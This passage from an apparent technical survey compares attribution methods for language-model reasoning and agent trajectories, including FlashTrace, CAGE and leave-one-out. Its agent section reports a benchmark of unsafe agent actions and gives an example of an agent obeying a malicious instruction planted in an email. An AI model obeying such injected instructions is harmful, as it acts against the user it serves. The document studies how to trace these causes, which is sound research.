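| Follow a variable through six assignments | 5% | 66% | 0.458 | 0.122 |
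| HotpotQA | 33% | 38% | 0.133 | 0.033 |

The comparison puts leave-one-out at a disadvantage. Pan, Liu and colleagues used it to explain only the final answer, with the reasoning held fixed, but the deletion test measured the probability of the reasoning and answer together. These correspond to the first and second scores in the museum example. Explaining both with leave-one-out would have taken the same number of forward passes and probably narrowed the gap. The leave-one-out results agree with those for Perturbation in the earlier comparison with DeltaTrace, so the same mismatch may partly explain ablation's low ranking there.

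The recursion made almost no difference on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. FlashTrace's deletion score was 0.127 without it and 0.128 with it. Leave-one-out scored 0.249 on the same questions, so nearly all of FlashTrace's advantage there must come from something else.

FlashTrace was over 130 times faster than Information Flow Routes, the fastest competing method, when the input had 100 tokens and the output had 5,000. It took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes. The advantage was much smaller on longer inputs from HotpotQA, where FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds at 4,096 tokens and Information Flow Routes took 12.7.

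Pan, Liu and colleagues state that FlashTrace measures how much information flows from a token to the output, not the causal effect of removing that token. They also warn that the scores become vague when evidence is spread thinly over many tokens.

### Tracing ablation scores through a graph

Ablation scores can also be traced back through the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes CAGE, a method that works with leave-one-out or any other way of scoring earlier text. For each sentence the model wrote, CAGE scores the effect of every earlier sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and divides the rest by their total so that they add up to 1. These shares are the weights of the links in a graph. To find a source sentence's influence on the answer, CAGE multiplies the shares along each path from that sentence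 to the answer, then adds up the products.

Suppose the answer "nine" gets 10% of its support directly from sentence 3 and 90% from the reasoning. Suppose also that the reasoning gets 80% of its support from sentence 3 and 20% from sentence 1. Sentence 3 then scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82, and sentence 1 scores 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removes each unit of the input and the reasoning once and records the change in the log-probability of every later unit in the same forward pass. The links therefore don't require a separate set of evaluations for every sentence the model wrote. An input of 160 passages and a response of 144 sentences would need about 305 evaluations.

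Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the direct effects of the prompt. With leave-one-out scores from Qwen3-8B, CAGE improved the deletion score from 0.305 to 0.230 on MoreHopQA and from 0.195 to 0.154 on arithmetic problems. It did better in all 120 deletion tests, which covered four models, three datasets and five ways of computing the links.

The graph's simplifications can mislead. In the example, sentence 1 gets 0.18 because it supplied the museum's name, even though the answer depended only on the closing time. The graph doesn't show which part of a reasoning sentence the answer depended on. And because the shares always add up to 1, the prompt gets full credit even if the answer came from the model's training. Allowing negative scores and dropping the normalization would avoid some of these problems, but Walker and Ewetz found that it made the results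 worse.

### Leave-one-out on agent trajectories

An agent's record mixes user messages, tool results, stored memories and the agent's own earlier steps. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, published in August 2026, tests whether attribution methods can find the component that caused a particular action. The benchmark has 1,351 trajectories:

- 409 in which the agent did what the user wanted;
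- 532 in which it did something unsafe;
- 410 in which it refused an unsafe request.

A tool call and its result count as one component. Each trajectory has one component labelled as the main cause, and some unsafe trajectories also have labelled intermediate steps. Language models helped produce and check the labels, and people reviewed them.

The benchmark compares leave-one-out with an incremental method. Leave-one-out keeps all the later components when it removes one. The incremental method adds the components in order and records how much each one raises the action's log-probability. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

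| Behavior and position of the cause | Trajectories | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action, cause just before it | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Intended action, cause further back | 292 | 12% | 47% |
| Unsafe action, cause just before it | 189 | 85% | 41% |
| Unsafe action, cause further back | 342 | 37% | 30% |
| Refusal, cause just before it | 205 | 95% | 18% |
| Refusal, cause further back | 204 | 45% | 13% |
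| All | 1,349 | 54% | 37% |

Always choosing the last component before the action would be right 38% of the time. Leave-one-out did clearly better than that, but the incremental method did not. All of leave-one-out's lead over the incremental method comes from cases where the cause was just before the action. When the cause was further back, leave-one-out found it 30% of the time and the incremental method 32%.

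This would happen if later steps repeat or build on the original cause. Suppose an agent reads a malicious instruction in an email, plans to carry it out, and then does so. Removing the email leaves the plan in place, so the action stays likely. The results for intermediate steps fit this explanation. Leave-one-out's top three components included 64% to 90% of the labelled steps that carried out an unsafe action, but only 21% to 29% of the earlier labelled steps that passed on the attacker's influence. However, the labels record what annotators considered the cause, so a low percentage doesn't prove that leave-one-out was wrong about the model.

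The alternative is to change a step and run the agent again from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this repeatedly and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. In a simulated test where two steps jointly caused the outcome, the method gave them Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third step about zero.

Rerunning an agent from a given step requires restoring its tools and files to their state at that step, as well as generating new text. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that claims about an agent's history require such a rerun from a saved state. It also relays a warning that regenerating the whole trajectory can change the steps before the intervention. The analyst then can't tell whether a different outcome came from the intervention or from those earlier changes.
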